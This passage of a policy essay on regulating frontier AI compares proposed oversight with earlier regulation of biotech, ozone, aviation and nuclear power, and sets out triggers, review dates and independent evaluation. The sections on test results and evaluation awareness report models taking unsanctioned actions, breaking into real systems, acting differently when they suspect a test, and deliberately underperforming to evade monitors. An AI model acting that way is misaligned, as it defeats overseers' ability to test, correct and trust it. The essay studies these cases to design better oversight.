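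Developers are already responding to near misses. After OpenAI's models were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It later paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's own report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low" because the year's incidents had made it less certain.

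But no law required these changes, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, notes that institutions also discounted evidence before the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima. A reporting duty would at least ensure that the next warning reaches people who aren't trying to launch a product.

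### Rules that came before a catastrophe

The best-known attempt to regulate a technology early began in 1974, when biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

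This was possible because relatively few laboratories could do the work, many depended on NIH money, no large industry had yet formed around it, and the rules were easy to change. But the absence of a disaster does not show that the rules prevented one, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The scientists who wanted to do the research also had a large part in deciding how to restrict it.

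The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, faced a powerful industry from the start. Governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists had confirmed that these were causing the hole over Antarctica, discovered in 1985. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts for every member, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within five years, rich countries had agreed to stop producing the worst chemicals almost entirely. It helped that only a few companies made them and that substitutes were expected soon. Governments acted before a catastrophe, but the ozone hole had already given them some evidence of harm.

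Balleisen and colleagues give the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as an example of regulation without a preceding crisis. Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let their owners trade permits to emit it. Most stations had to measure their emissions continuously, so the regulator did not have to rely on engineers' estimates. Acid rain did its damage slowly, and scientists had studied it for years.

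Congress also separated US nuclear regulation from promotion before a disaster, in 1974, but inspectors still relied on companies' records. Congress could have required them to inspect equipment without foreseeing the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped these earlier rules. A few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. But developers have far more money at stake than the scientists at Asilomar did, and they have no harmless substitute to sell. Measurements of AI systems are also much worse than those of sulphur dioxide.

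### What a government can settle now

Most decisions about AI oversight depend only partly on knowing how models will fail, so a government can settle one part of each now and leave another open.

| Decision | What a government can settle now | What depends on how AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paying evaluators | The regulator assigns them and pays them from a levy on developers | How many specialists it needs, and in what fields |
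| Leadership | The head of safety has a fixed term and needs technical experience | Which experience matters most |
| Legal footing | A statute creates the safety body and says to whom it reports | The technical rules it issues |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can go straight to the regulator, and employers cannot punish them | Very little |
| Incident reports | Developers report unauthorised actions even if they do no harm | Which minor errors to leave out |
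| Power to halt | The regulator can stop a release or internal use | Which findings justify doing so |
| Test thresholds | Who sets them, and when they must review them | The level of each threshold |
| Technical standards | Developers keep every original test record | Which tests to run |

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest of these to get right early, because a regulator can protect employees without knowing what they will reveal. The NRA learned of the false data at Hamaoka from a whistleblower after expert reviewers had missed it for years. Fixed terms have been less useful in the United States since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

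The US government has already improvised a power to halt access to AI models. According to Bike4Mind's archived notice *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models ended on June 12, 2026, three days after their release, following an export-control directive. Two weeks later, OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials can evidently act quickly when they want to. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, and an informal request leaves no decision for a court or another expert to examine. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons and say what would end the restriction.

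Governments could also create a permanent investigator before they need one. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, distinguishes learning to prepare for a crisis from preparing to learn from one, and suggests standing investigation bodies as a way to prepare to learn. Because the NTSB was a separate agency, it could criticise the FAA over the door-plug accident. When a test by Britain's AI Security Institute went wrong in July 2026, the institute and Anthropic each investigated their own role.

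Early choices about institutions can still be mistaken. A levy could make a regulator's budget depend on the industry's growth, and an approval requirement could delay a model that would have helped medical research. Other industries provide decades of evidence about these problems, but there is no comparable evidence about the right score on a test of biological knowledge.

### Review dates and triggers

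Collingridge thought his dilemma could be overcome, and he favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. For AI, a legislature could set the duties in law and let the regulator set the numerical thresholds, with a fixed date for reviewing them. The old thresholds should stay in force until the regulator replaces them. Otherwise a company could escape a threshold by delaying the review.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, includes sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. The clauses are meant to stop the state from abusing its power to demand information. That is a real danger, but expiry dates also suit an industry that can wait for the powers to lapse. The extra funding that Congress authorized for aircraft certification lapsed after three years, when the FAA still needed more experts. It would be safer to put expiry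 dates on the most intrusive powers and make the regulator itself permanent.

A pre-agreed trigger commits everyone to a response before they know which company it will affect. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show why this would help. Graders estimated that the work that teams produced with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it.

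A regulator could turn such a test into a trigger as follows:

1. Before the test, it sets a level, such as a feasibility score of 5.
2. It chooses the graders, who do not work for the developer.
3. If any plan reaches the level, the developer must restrict access to the model at once.
4. The regulator can lift the restriction, but only with published reasons.
5. It reviews the level every six months, and after any serious incident.

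The figures here are only illustrations, and a poorly chosen level would do less harm than usual because a review would soon follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company itself updated its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research by August. Those changes may have been improvements, but under a trigger system the regulator would decide on such changes.

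Events outside the laboratory can also serve as triggers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the course of a type of incident into six phases and matches them with measures, much as governments plan for pandemics. Early signs might call for closer monitoring, while later phases could bring mandatory reports, audits or a new certification.

Companies will try to stay just within any fixed limit, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake simulations. A regulator should therefore vary its tests and keep some secret, and a result below the trigger should not entitle a developer to approval.

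### A release review put through the five tests

Suppose a country requires an outside review before a developer releases a frontier model. The developer chooses and pays a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests models or audits their developers. The developer runs most of the tests and sends the evaluator a report. An office in the commerce ministry, set up by the minister's order, then has ten days to object. If it does nothing, the developer can release the model.

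This looks like independent oversight, but it would repeat weaknesses of all three regulators.

| Test | Weakness in the review | Where it appeared before | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The ministry also promotes the AI industry | The MMS both leased the seabed and regulated drilling | A safety body with no duty to promote AI |
| Personnel | The evaluator wants the developer's next contract | Boeing decides the pay and careers of its ODA unit members | The regulator assigns and pays the evaluator |
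| Evidence | The developer chooses which results to report | The NRA saw only the simulations that Chubu selected | The evaluator gets every record and repeats a sample of tests |
| Refusal | The office must find a problem within ten days | The 2018 law made the FAA justify limits on delegation | No release without written approval |
| Durability | The next minister can abolish the office | One Interior secretary's order undid another's | A statute that creates the office |

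Real reviews have had some of these weaknesses. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had relied solely on the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. If a developer did use such a veto, the public might never learn that the review existed.

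The weakness in evidence is the hardest to spot from outside. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the British institute's 43 test runs, or about 21%. If a model misbehaves this often and its developer tests it in batches of 20 independent runs, each batch has less than a 1% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Across 100 batches, however, the chance of getting at least one clean batch is about 60%. The developer could submit that batch with every record intact, and the evaluator would find nothing wrong with it.

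Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results. Developers could likewise log each safety test with the regulator before running it, and explain any that they abandoned. The evaluator could then ask for the missing batches. A developer could still run secret tests, but its employees would know that the tests were illegal and could report them.

The reformed review would take longer, so a developer might try to avoid it by describing a new model as a minor update, much as Boeing kept amending the 737's original certificate. An AI regulator would need to test the new version and then decide for itself whether the change was minor.

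### Speed, expertise and borders

The comparison with older industries weakens where AI moves faster than they do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models on November 9. Version 5 had appeared on June 9 and version 5.1 on September 1. At that pace, if an AI regulator took as long to propose disclosure rules as the FAA did, more than three years, it would be about 15 versions behind when it proposed them.

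*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes. Decisions about pay or whistleblowers do not go out of date with each new model, so there is less reason to postpone them.

Expertise outside the companies is scarce too. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most regulators lack the computers to test frontier models and cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry. The FAA delegated for similar reasons, but it could draw on a century of aviation engineering. Few people have tested a frontier model, and many of them work for developers.

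A small outside body can uncover a good deal by asking for records, even if it has fewer engineers than the company it is examining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth, from January, only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The NRA's request for the original reports from Chubu's contractor had a similar effect on Chubu.

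National borders are a bigger obstacle. Japan can keep a dangerous reactor shut, and a country can ban an aircraft from its airspace whatever the FAA decides. A government can remove an AI service from its market, but people elsewhere can still use the model, and its effects may cross the border. A strict country might also lose influence if developers moved away.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU's code and US state laws were converging on safety policies written by developers, and recommended that China require them too. Similar documents would make it easier for regulators to share information. But they would not let one country check another's models, and Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' inner workings. The Montreal Protocol restricted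 trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could restrict their access to advanced chips, though models would be much harder to stop at a border than chemicals because they can be downloaded.

### Models that recognise a test

An independent evaluator with every record and plenty of time could still get a misleading result if the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers call such detection evaluation awareness.

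Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 describes how investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. This awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct the other test results for the effect of this awareness.

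A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The 34% could also be too low an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut when it doesn't suspect a test, because it may sometimes have guessed that it was in one.

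OpenAI has the same problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade site Forkast. This figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the two organisations measured different things. OpenAI revised its system card in September to stress that an absence of observed failures does not show a model is reliable in other settings. The company also found that, when instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. A model that hides an ability could therefore avoid setting off a trigger designed to detect it.

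XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained why newer Claude models attacked less often in the repeated July scenario. Both had studied the same incident, and the institute had no commercial reason to favour either answer, so more independence would not have resolved the disagreement.

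Car regulators once faced a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers knew the cars did this, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer's staff could therefore mislead an evaluator even while answering every question honestly.

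The equivalent of a road test is to study how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 real tasks from inside the company, and it monitors the released model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. A regulator could require such monitoring and compare the results with those of pre-release tests. It could also make evaluators repeat tests with and without clues that the model is being tested, and treat a large difference as a reason to withhold approval. The monitoring records belong to the developer, so the regulator would need a right to inspect a random sample of them. Because the records also contain customers' private conversations and code, the law would have to limit what inspectors could read and keep.
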